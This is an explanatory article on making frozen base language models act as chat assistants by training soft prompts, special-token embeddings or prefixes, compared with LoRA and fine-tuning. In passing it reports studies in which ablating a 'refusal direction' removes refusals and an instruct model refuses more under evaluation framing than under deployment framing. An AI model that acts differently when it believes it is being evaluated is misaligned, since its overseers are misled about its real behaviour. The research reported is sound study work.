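# Turning a frozen language model into a chat assistant by training only soft prompts or special-token embeddings

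## Base models, chat templates and the parameters that can be trained at the input

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. A chat assistant has the narrower task of answering questions in a suitable form, stopping when the answer is complete, and declining some requests. Developers usually get this behaviour by training the weights further, which produces an instruct model. Another method needs far fewer resources. It leaves all the original weights unchanged, or frozen, and trains only a few extra vectors that the network processes alongside the user's text. These vectors have to supply most of the assistant's behaviour if the frozen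 model is a base model, whereas an instruct model already has that behaviour in its weights.

### From text to the next token

A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai et al., 2023) describes a model that will serve as a running example, with 7 billion parameters, a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The width means that each token enters the network as a list of 4,096 numbers, called its embedding. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per vocabulary entry.

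The vectors then pass through the layers. In each layer, attention lets a position draw on the positions before it. Fixed matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. For a position with query q, attention outputs Σ aⱼvⱼ, a weighted sum of the values at that position and all earlier ones. The weights aⱼ sum to one and are proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is the key at position j and d is the dimension of the keys. A feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Earlier text therefore affects later text only through keys and values, so anything that supplies keys and values can act like earlier text.

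*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) writes the last step as softmax(Wh), where h is the top-layer vector at the current position and W is an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row's dot product with h gives a token its score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit.

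### One question in two forms

As raw text, the question "What is the capital of France?" is the start of a document that could continue in many ways.

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model given a question about one country's capital might continue by asking for the capital of Germany, then of Italy. The model is working correctly, since quizzes and worksheets contain long runs of questions and nothing in the text marks this one as awaiting a reply.

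Lambert also gives a real example in which a base model and an instruct model both produce the correct fact but behave differently. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was," Llama 3.1 405B Base answered George W. Bush, then continued with text about an executive order, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an instruct model, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences.

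A chat template supplies the missing signal. It is a fixed pattern of markers that separates the system message (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), the user's turns and the assistant's turns. The markers are special tokens, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as reserved vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content. In ChatML, an OpenAI format that many open models have adopted, each complete turn consists of a start marker, the role name, a line break, the text and an end marker. The question about France goes in a user turn, after a system turn with text such as "You are a helpful assistant." The string then ends with the opening of an assistant turn, which is a start marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. For a model with the right training, the most probable continuation is an answer followed by an end marker,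 where the software stops generating.

Ordinary words could also mark the turns of a chat. Bai and colleagues discuss an older format that puts "human:" and "assistant:" before the turns. They grant that a base model picks it up easily, but object that the model may confuse these common words with the same words elsewhere in a text. Markers that never occur in pretraining avoid this confusion, but a base model has had no chance to learn anything about them. Instruct models, by contrast, are trained with the template, and Google's *Gemma* (2024) warns that leaving it out puts them outside their training distribution and will very likely worsen their output.

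Templates also differ between model families. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces the Llama 3.1 template, which puts each role name between two header markers, and the Qwen2.5 template, which puts only a start marker before it. Some recent base models are released with their markers already trained. Qwen trained the turn markers of Qwen3.5-9B-Base so that LoRA, a way of updating weights that takes little compute, works with the official template without training embeddings.

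### The parts of assistant behaviour

"Acting as an assistant" involves several abilities, and a model can have some without the others, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the rest.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether base models answer a question or merely continue its text. They gave the models 500 mathematics questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output was an answer, good or bad. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often when it received the bare question, and a suitable template raised the rate for the DeepSeek and Llama models. The Qwen2.5 base models answered 100% of the time with no template. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen2.5 pretraining data included questions joined to answers, and Bai and colleagues state that they mixed instruction data into the pretraining of the earlier Qwen models. "Base model"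 therefore describes a stage in a developer's process, and a model at that stage may already have assistant habits. If a Qwen base model answers questions when given a trained vector, the vector may have contributed little to that ability.

Format following means giving an answer in the required form, such as valid JSON or text inside a pair of tags, whether or not the answer is correct. A program can often check the format without access to the correct answer.

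Base models usually stop without further training. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, drew 100 samples for each of 100 prompts on four kinds of task, from the base and instruct versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They counted the samples that reached 4,000 tokens without an end marker. The highest share for a base model was 4.3%, on coding, and most were below 2%; no instruct model exceeded 0.12%. But the count does not distinguish a model that stops after its answer from one that goes on to invent more questions before stopping, which would make a poor assistant. Models whose weights have been trained for chat can also fail to stop. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) includes a response from a Qwen3.5 model that settled on a simple request for clarification, labelled it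 as final, and then kept returning to the same closing passage without ending.

The remaining parts are more demanding. Following varied instructions means doing what the user requests across many kinds of task, including kinds absent from training. Refusing means declining harmful requests, and a fair test also counts the harmless requests that the model declines. Holding a role means keeping to the system message and to the assistant's side of the conversation over several turns. In Lambert's example, a chatbot is told to talk like a pirate. Asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, it replies "Oh just 6", and the user asks whether it is sure. The next reply has to stay in character, treat the earlier answer as the chatbot's own, and stop without writing the user's next line.

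Updating the weights teaches a model some of these parts together and quickly. Lambert describes a small exercise that trains a base model, OLMo 2 1B, on example conversations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

### Three places for a trained vector

The network's computation on a conversation can be pictured as a grid, with one column for each position in the text, running left to right. The bottom cell of each column holds the token's embedding, which for ordinary text comes from the embedding table. The frozen weights compute the cells above it, which hold the outputs of the 32 layers and, at the top, the scores for the next token.

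A soft prompt is a set of trained vectors added to the model's input, usually before the text. Prompt tuning trains only these vectors. Training can set them to any values, so they match no words, but the frozen layers process them as if they were word embeddings. Li, Su and Collier (2025) write the lengthened input as [P; E(x)] in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning*, where E(x) holds the embeddings of the real text and P is a matrix of m trained vectors, each as wide as an embedding.

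Training the embeddings of new special tokens also changes only bottom cells, but it does so through the table. Whenever a marker occurs in the conversation, its trained row fills the bottom cell of that column. The same vector can therefore appear at the start of every turn, including the position just before the reply, whereas an ordinary soft prompt appears once, at the front. (A token also has an output row, by which the model scores it as the next token, and in some models that row is a separate set of numbers.)

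Prefix tuning also adds columns at the left, but it trains their cells in all 32 layers. It stores keys and values, and in every layer the attention sum described earlier runs over the prefix's key-value pairs as well as those of the real tokens.

Prefix tuning leaves the weights unchanged but writes directly into the model's internal computation, so a prefix can do more than anything at the input can. Researchers usually classify prefixes as prompts, and Li and Liang, who took their inspiration from prompting, describe the prefix as a run of "virtual tokens". Any soft prompt at the front of the text has an equivalent prefix, obtained by running the soft prompt through the frozen layers and storing the resulting keys and values. The reverse does not hold. In the running example, ten soft-prompt vectors contain 40,960 free numbers, which determine every key and value above them. A prefix of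 ten positions has about 2.6 million free numbers, so nearly all of its possible settings are ones that no soft prompt or typed text could produce. Li and Liang make the point less formally, calling input embeddings less expressive than intervention in every layer. They add that a prefix avoids the long path from the bottom of the network to the top.

### Weight updates, and the numbers side by side

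Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model. Its main drawback, according to *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), is that each new task produces a set of weight changes as large as the model itself. LoRA instead keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank of 8 makes B 4,096 by 8 and A 8 by 4,096, so only 65,536 numbers are trained. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

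LoRA is a weight update, like full fine-tuning, though it can be confused with prompt tuning because LoRA papers describe the original weights as frozen. LoRA adds a trained low-rank matrix BA to the original weight matrix W₀, so the layer multiplies every token's activations by W₀ + BA, including those of the user's question. After training, the sum can permanently replace W₀. A soft prompt leaves W₀ unchanged and takes up space in the context instead.

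The table below gives the number of trainable parameters for the 7-billion-parameter model, which has width 4,096 and 32 layers. The LoRA row assumes the common setting of rank 8 on the query and value matrices of each layer, 64 matrices in total.

| Trained part | Calculation | Numbers | Share of 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two new template tokens (input rows) | 2 × 4,096 | 8,192 | 0.0001% |
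| Soft prompt of 10 vectors | 10 × 4,096 | 40,960 | 0.0006% |
| Prefix of 10 positions | 10 × 32 × 2 × 4,096 | 2,621,440 | 0.04% |
| LoRA | 64 × 2 × 4,096 × 8 | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | about 7,000,000,000 | 100% |

*BaLoRA* (2026) describes LoRA as adding a pair of matrices to every linear layer, which would give a larger parameter count than the LoRA figure here. Even so, this figure is about 100 times that of the soft prompt and 512 times that of the two template tokens. The prefix resembles a soft prompt, but its parameter count is much closer to LoRA's.

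The parameter counts in the table don't rank the methods by power, and enlarging a soft prompt will not necessarily make it as capable as LoRA. A soft prompt of 1,024 vectors would match the LoRA count, but when Hu and colleagues tried the methods on GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, performance dropped significantly with more than 256 input vectors, or more than 32 positions in the layer-wise version. They suspect that adding more vectors moves the input further from the pretraining data.

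Accuracy also depends on where the trainable parameters are placed. On WikiSQL, which tests turning questions into database queries, training 3.2 million parameters at the input reached 63.1% accuracy, and training 20.2 million spread across the layers reached 70.1%. LoRA reached 73.4% with 4.7 million, close to the 73.8% of full fine-tuning. The gap between input vectors and LoRA was smaller on MultiNLI, where the model only has to label how two sentences relate. There the input vectors scored 88.6% and LoRA scored 91.7%. These are single-task results from the team that proposed LoRA.

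## What text prompts draw out of a base model

Ordinary text already changes what a frozen model does, so the benefit of a trained vector is only its improvement over a good written prompt. In principle, the best soft prompt of a given length is at least as good as any written prompt of that length, since it could copy the written prompt's embeddings exactly, but the written prompt needs no training.

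### Three examples in place of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to turn base models into assistants with a written prompt alone. Their prompt, URIAL, is a fixed 1,011-token text placed before every question. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three example questions with answers. One question is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one comes from a user who wants to torture a friend who stole money. The answers read like ChatGPT's, with an engaging opening, numbered points where they fit and a friendly summary. The method relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without changing its weights.

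Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and engagement, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety. On the ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with examples in an ordinary style and 4.33 with URIAL, while its official chat version averaged 4.47. On Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, URIAL slightly outscored the official instruct models. Some of that success may reflect the scoring, since rating answers on clarity and engagement favours the style of URIAL's examples.

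In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

| Model | URIAL, turn 1 | Instruct, turn 1 | URIAL, turn 2 | Instruct, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
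| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The base model with URIAL won the first turn only on Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, which Lin and colleagues had both used. On the newer Llama models it lost by more than a point, perhaps because their developers had become better at post-training, the weight training that follows pretraining. URIAL did worse on the second turn with every model. Its examples contain only one turn each. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, so a good part of the second-turn gap came from the prompt rather than the frozen weights.

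Adding examples to the prompt helped until first-turn scores levelled off at 10 to 30 examples. Choosing the examples by their effect on the score worked better. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates, kept the one that raised the benchmark score most, and repeated the search twice, which took Llama-3.1-8B from 6.95 to 7.81. This search is a crude way of training a prompt, and it tuned the prompt to that benchmark. On a separate benchmark, AlpacaEval, the win rate rose only from 7.28% to 8.19%.

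In the most informative comparison, Zhao and colleagues used the same examples for prompting and for fine-tuning. On first turns, Mistral-7B-v0.2 did equally well either way with up to 50 examples. Llama-3.1-8B did better with prompting when given 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. None of the examples had a second turn. Fine-tuning on more of them still improved the second-turn score, but putting more of them in the prompt lowered it below that of the base model with no examples. The researchers suspect that the prompted model overfits to the style of the examples.

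### How little has to change

Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its text. Lin and colleagues always selected the most probable token and penalised repetition. Zhao and colleagues found that, with those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Any test of a trained vector has to hold such settings fixed, or researchers may attribute to the vector an improvement that came from the repetition penalty.

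The examples seem to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 with only the three answers in the prompt, almost the same as with the full prompt. It scored 5.90 with only the questions, and 4.13 with the questions paired with answers from unrelated categories.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found something similar by updating weights. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed. When an automatic judge compared its answers with those of a model trained on the complete pairs, the response-only model won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time. A model trained only on poems won 22.9% of the time and answered unrelated questions in prose. One trained on chess games won 2.1% of the time and replied to nearly everything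 with chess moves.

Hewitt and colleagues propose that the base model already associates instructions with suitable responses but gives all such responses a low probability. To test this, they measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response written for another instruction. Base Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%. The test is easy because the other response is usually about a different subject.

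They then left the weights alone and wrote a correction by hand. At each step, the probability of the next token w after the text x becomes

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Three rules determine p_rules. The first raises the score of the end marker steadily as the response grows, the second shifts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, and the third penalises any token that has already appeared. Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons. Dropping the end-marker rule cut that to 10.4%, and dropping either of the others left it between 14% and 17%. The second rule lowers the scores of words such as "I" and "We", because the base model tended to begin mistaken refusals with them.

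So a correction that contains no information about any task turns a model that continues documents into one that usually answers. The answers are not especially good. The comparison model had 7 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on about a thousand examples, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of the three sample responses they print a really good answer.

Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 instructions and checked how the base model ranked each token the chat model chose. The chosen token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The disagreements were mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However" and "sorry", and were largest near the start of an answer. Because the base model was reading the chat model's words up to each point, the test shows only how well it continues an answer already under way. Hewitt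 and colleagues add that a weak chess engine might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but the other 5% could still be very hard to find.

### Refusals before any refusal training

Base models also refuse some requests. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase like "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Kissane and colleagues report that both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

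Copies of ChatGPT's refusals on the web could explain this for two of the models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. But LLaMA 1 7B was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, and it still refused about half the time. Its refusals were blunter, and many cited ignorance or inability. A comment under the post reports a test of Pythia 12B, an older model with public training data. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests when given only "User" and "Assistant" labels, and all of them after a sentence describing a helpful, polite assistant, though again often by claiming not to understand. Phrase-matching counts "I can't help, I don't know how" as a refusal, and people often write that online.

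Kissane and colleagues also measured the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless requests, which they called the refusal direction. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, as it does in chat models, which suggests that later training strengthened an existing mechanism. Removing it from base LLaMA 1 did not have this effect, so later training may have built something different there.

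A text prompt can greatly raise a base model's safety score. In tests by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 out of 5 for safety with a plain template and 4.88 with only URIAL's opening description and the renewable-energy example. The example contains no refusal, but the description states that the assistant may decline.

Results from a newer model suggest that post-training does more than amplify the base model's existing behavior. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B on the same prompts, framed as a safety evaluation, as real deployment or neutrally. Post-training raised the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points under the evaluation framing, 18.6 under deployment and 21.8 under the neutral one. The base model was most cautious under the deployment framing, but the instruct model was more cautious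 under evaluation than under deployment. This is a small pilot, but uniformly strengthening the base model's tendencies would not have produced that reversal. The base model's responses also averaged 433 tokens, compared with 31 for the instruct model.

### Assistant data in pretraining

*Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of another base model that, like the Qwen models, was trained partly on instruction data. After the main pretraining run, its developers trained the model on another 100 billion selected tokens, a stage known as midtraining. About 1.1 billion of those tokens came from a set of assistant conversations, 5 billion from Flan (a collection of tasks phrased as instructions), and roughly 8 billion from written-out reasoning. The stated purpose was to prepare the model for post-training.

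When the Olmo 3 team kept the ChatML markers in the training conversations in a trial run, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had begun to emit the markers in its answers, which broke the program that reads the answers. Writing the same template in ordinary text lowered the score by only about three points. The team removed both the markers and the text template, and separated the messages with blank lines. The base model was therefore trained on over a million assistant conversations without turn markers, so training new marker embeddings on it links them to behavior the model has already partly learned.

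Other models differ, even within a family. Kissane and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 base model handled its chat template without trouble, while the Gemma 2 base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produces gibberish when the prompt contains the template's special tokens, and concludes that the chat format is a product of post-training. That conclusion seems right for this checkpoint, but it does not hold for Qwen 1.5 or for Qwen3.5-9B-Base, whose turn markers Qwen trained before release.

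For many base models, nobody outside the company can check whether the pretraining data included instruction data or other models' outputs. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that training on other models' outputs cannot be ruled out for recent Llama and Mistral base models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such outputs. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. Response-only training gave nearly the same win rate (43.7%) as in the original experiments, which is better evidence about ordinary pretraining than any result from a Qwen model. By contrast, *FineInstructions* (2026) describes 1.8-billion-parameter models pretrained only on instructions with answers.

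Contamination can also make a prompt harmful. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models answer every question without a template. They also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems under different prompts. It solved 69.0% when given only the question, 61.6% after four worked examples, 50.6% in Qwen's chat template, and none in a template that describes a conversation and asks for tagged reasoning. If a soft prompt trained on this model scored 65% and was compared only with the chat template, it would appear to improve the model's mathematics, even though the model does better with no prompt.

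### The template once the weights are trained

*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains why the chat template works differently in an instruct model. In instruction-tuning data, the text after the assistant marker is always a successful response, so the marker becomes a reliable sign that one comes next, unlike any string in ordinary web text.

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured how much what a model says about itself depends on the template and how much on the weights. He asked eight pairs of base and instruct models, with up to 9 billion parameters, about themselves. One prompt, for example, asked them to describe what happens computationally as they respond. A language model then judged whether each response claimed feelings or contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI".

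| Condition | Disclaimers | Claims of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Instruct model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Instruct model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

With plain text prompts, switching from the base weights to the trained weights raised the rate of disclaimers by 24 points. Adding the template to the trained weights raised it by another 17. Claims of experience also rose with the trained weights but almost vanished when the template was added, so the template does more than amplify what the weights already do. The study did not test a base model with the template, so it cannot show what the template's markers would do before training has given them a meaning.

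Maczan also replaced the template with a vector. He computed the average difference in middle-layer activations between responses with and without a disclaimer, then added it at every generated token while an instruct model ran on plain text. In Llama 3.1 8B, the disclaimer rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the real template. In Gemma 2 9B, it rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the vector overshot, and a random vector of the same size also had a large effect, so that result is harder to interpret. One fixed vector can therefore replace a template, at least for this habit. But post-training had already built the habit into the weights, so this result is no evidence that a vector could create it in a base model.

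### What a successful prompt proves

Lin and colleagues read their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use. A successful prompt does prove that the model can answer well on those inputs without any change to its weights.

The success of prompting does not show that post-training works the same way or adds nothing else. The second-turn results suggest that it does add something, since fine-tuning on single-turn examples carried over to longer conversations and prompting with them did not. The success of prompting also does not show where the behaviour came from, which in Olmo 3 could be web text or a million assistant conversations.

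A base model's failure on a prompt is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's output is not clearly an attempt at a correct answer, because pretraining rewards likely text, whether or not it is true. A good textbook may print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake, and a model that reproduces this pattern is doing what it learned to do. They conclude that researchers can't safely generalise from base models' reasoning errors to instruct models. The argument is weaker for base models trained on many correct answers to instructions, but a single failed prompt can still be very misleading. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero with one template and 69.0% with no template.

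Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the dispute into a question of quantity. They define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The measure puts prompts, trained parameters and compressed training data on one scale, since the program may contain any of them. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs as small as 151 kilobytes reached strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a pretrained checkpoint typically took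 megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened the necessary program by orders of magnitude. Revealing an ability can thus take a great deal of information, which post-training moves into the weights.

On this scale, URIAL's 1,011 tokens take about 2 kilobytes. A soft prompt of ten vectors for the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 82 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, and the LoRA setting from the earlier table takes about 8 megabytes. Ten trained vectors could therefore hold about 40 times as much information as the URIAL prompt, if training can find values that the frozen layers can use.

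## Prompt tuning on conversations

Prompt tuning uses gradient descent to search for usable soft prompt values. Each training example is a conversation with a good reply, and training adjusts these values until the frozen model gives that reply a high probability.

### The training loop

The software writes each conversation out in a template and looks up the embeddings of its tokens. It places m trainable vectors, P, in front of them and runs the frozen model on the whole sequence. Training then minimises

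L(P) = − Σ_{t ∈ A} log p_θ(x_t | P, x_{<t}),

where θ stands for the frozen weights, x_{<t} for the tokens before position t, and A for the positions of the assistant's tokens, including the end marker that closes each reply. This is the cross-entropy loss. A term is zero if the model was certain of the correct token and grows as the token's probability falls.

The user's words and the system message still enter the model as context, but they are outside A, so the loss does not train P to predict what users ask. Including the end marker trains the model to stop. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) trains soft prompts that make frozen Qwen and Llama models rate chatbot replies as human annotators do. The only tokens in its loss are a digit from 1 to 5 and the end marker.

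```
P = initial m × d matrix
for each batch of conversations:
    E      = embed(tokens)              # frozen table
    scores = model(concat(P, E))        # frozen layers
    loss   = cross_entropy(scores, next tokens, assistant tokens only)
    g      = gradient of loss with respect to P
    P      = optimiser_step(P, g)       # nothing else changes
save P
```

The gradient step takes the most computation. To find how a small change in P would alter the loss, the software has to work backward from the output scores through every layer to the input.

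### What freezing saves

Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every number it trains. Fully fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model therefore means storing 14 billion extra numbers in memory, while training a soft prompt of ten vectors means storing 81,920. Freezing the model also avoids computing a gradient for each weight matrix.

Training a soft prompt still requires a backward pass, which uses the intermediate results of the frozen layers, and these take up more memory as conversations get longer. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that, on an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, training a soft prompt on four examples at a time took about as much peak memory as training a rank-16 LoRA on one. That saving is useful, but it is much smaller than the reduction in trainable parameters, since the LoRA had thousands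 of times as many.

Storage shrinks far more. The soft prompts in that study took up 18 to 50 kilobytes each, compared with 666 megabytes for the LoRA that matched their accuracy. One copy of the model can also serve many soft prompts at once, since each conversation in a batch can use its own. But a soft prompt adds m positions to every context, which *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, counts as a drawback.

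Using less compute per training step also doesn't guarantee using less compute for the whole run. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* that prompt tuning took much longer to converge than full fine-tuning when they trained RoBERTa-large, an older language model, to judge how two sentences relate.

### The result on T5

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. They used T5, a family of models that process the input with one stack of layers and generate the output with another. They tested the method on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks such as answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. For each task and each of five model sizes, they trained a separate soft prompt, usually of 100 vectors.

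Full fine-tuning was clearly better on the smaller models, but the gap shrank as the models grew. At 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters per task. They also did well on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia passages, the prompt-tuned model scored 66.8 on textbook questions, against 54.3 for the fully fine-tuned one. However, it scored higher on only four of the six unfamiliar datasets tested.

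These results are weak evidence about open-ended chat. A SuperGLUE answer is usually a label or a short phrase, and each soft prompt served one task. A chat prompt has to handle every kind of request with the same vectors and steer replies of hundreds of tokens over several turns. Scale alone doesn't remove the difficulty, since trained input vectors performed worse than LoRA even on GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger than the largest T5.

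Prompt tuning has a further limitation for any base model with a strong habit of its own. T5's pretraining had taught it to fill gaps in text and to begin every output with a special gap marker. Lester and colleagues suspected that a soft prompt would struggle to override this, so they first trained all of T5's weights on ordinary text continuation for up to 100,000 steps, a tenth of the length of the original pretraining. When they skipped this stage, only two of the five sizes worked well. On many tasks the mid-sized models never learned to produce a valid label and scored zero. The 11-billion-parameter model worked well without the extra stage, but the results for the other sizes depended on updating the weights first.

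### Length, starting values, learning rate and position

Published soft prompts range from one vector to a few hundred, and no single length suits every case. Lester and colleagues found that most sizes of T5 needed more than one vector but gained little beyond 20, and that the larger models did slightly worse beyond 100. The largest did well with one. Janusko and colleagues tried 4 to 32 and settled on 32. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which used only ten training images per task, prompts of one to three vectors worked best. On one dataset, an eight-vector prompt lowered the detection score to 5.9, from 27.6 with no soft prompt.

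A soft prompt's starting values can be random or copied from real words. On T5, copying the embeddings of the task's labels worked best in small models, but the choice made no difference at 11 billion parameters. Janusko and colleagues copied the words of a short rating instruction, repeating them to fill all 32 positions. This generally helped the Llama models, while random values did slightly better on Qwen 3.5 9B. In the image experiments, the best starting value was the embedding of a single space, which doesn't change the prompt's meaning. It averaged 12.4, compared with 9.6 for words describing the task and 8.9 for the model with no soft prompt.

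For a chat assistant, the obvious way to initialize P is with the token embeddings of a written prompt that already works. Training then starts from that prompt's performance, so any improvement on held-out conversations is a gain over the written prompt. The drawback is that P needs as many vectors as the written prompt has tokens.

Learning rates for soft prompts are much higher than for model weights. Lester and colleagues used 0.3 for soft prompts and 0.001 for full fine-tuning, while the image study used 0.005 for soft prompts and 0.00005 for LoRA. A handful of vectors probably has to change much more than millions of weights do to have the same effect. Li and colleagues list slow convergence and sensitivity to both the learning rate and the starting values among the method's weaknesses.

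That sensitivity shows up when researchers repeat a run. In the image study, three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 24.1, 11.0 and 13.2 on one dataset, so a single good run is weak evidence. Re-evaluating a finished prompt changed scores by about half a point or less, so nearly all the variation came from training. LoRA varied less on six of eight datasets. A low validation loss can also be misleading. Soft prompts that started from the average word embedding had the lowest loss on every dataset, but they had the best detection score on only two, including ties. Qwen 3.5 9B was far steadier in the rating experiments, which had 9,615 training examples.

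The position of the vectors also matters. Vectors at the front produce the same keys and values in every conversation, whereas the keys and values of vectors placed later can depend on the text before them. In the image study, vectors between the image and the question averaged 12.4, and vectors in front of both averaged 9.6. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) puts its vectors inside the chat template, where the system message normally goes. That suits the instruct model used in the paper, but not a base model that was never trained on the template.

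### Written answers, distillation and preferences

The simplest training signal is a set of correct answers. Janusko and colleagues measured models' agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. Given a short written rubric, Qwen 3.5 9B scored −0.398 at rating toxicity. The full guideline written for the human annotators raised this to 0.757 without any training. Soft prompts added to the short rubric beat both written versions for every model and every quality rated, although the researchers used the test set to pick the better of two initialization methods. For Qwen's toxicity ratings, the full guideline alone produced most of the gain that soft prompts achieved over the short rubric.

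They also added untrained random vectors as a control, which other studies should do too. The random vectors sometimes improved the worst baselines, apparently by stopping the model from giving nearly everything the same score. Trained vectors still did better in almost all cases.

Another signal is distillation, in which a teacher model supplies the answers. The teacher can be the same frozen model with a written prompt s. If it samples answers y to questions x, the expected loss splits in two:

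E[−log p(y | x, P)] = H(teacher) + KL(teacher ‖ model with P).

H measures the teacher's randomness, which P cannot affect. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero only when they are equal. Training on enough sampled answers therefore brings the model with P closer to the teacher. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a version that minimises the divergence directly. The teacher was Gemma 3 4B IT, an instruct model, told to "Be concise." Four trained vectors closed 97% of the gap between the model without that instruction and the model with it.

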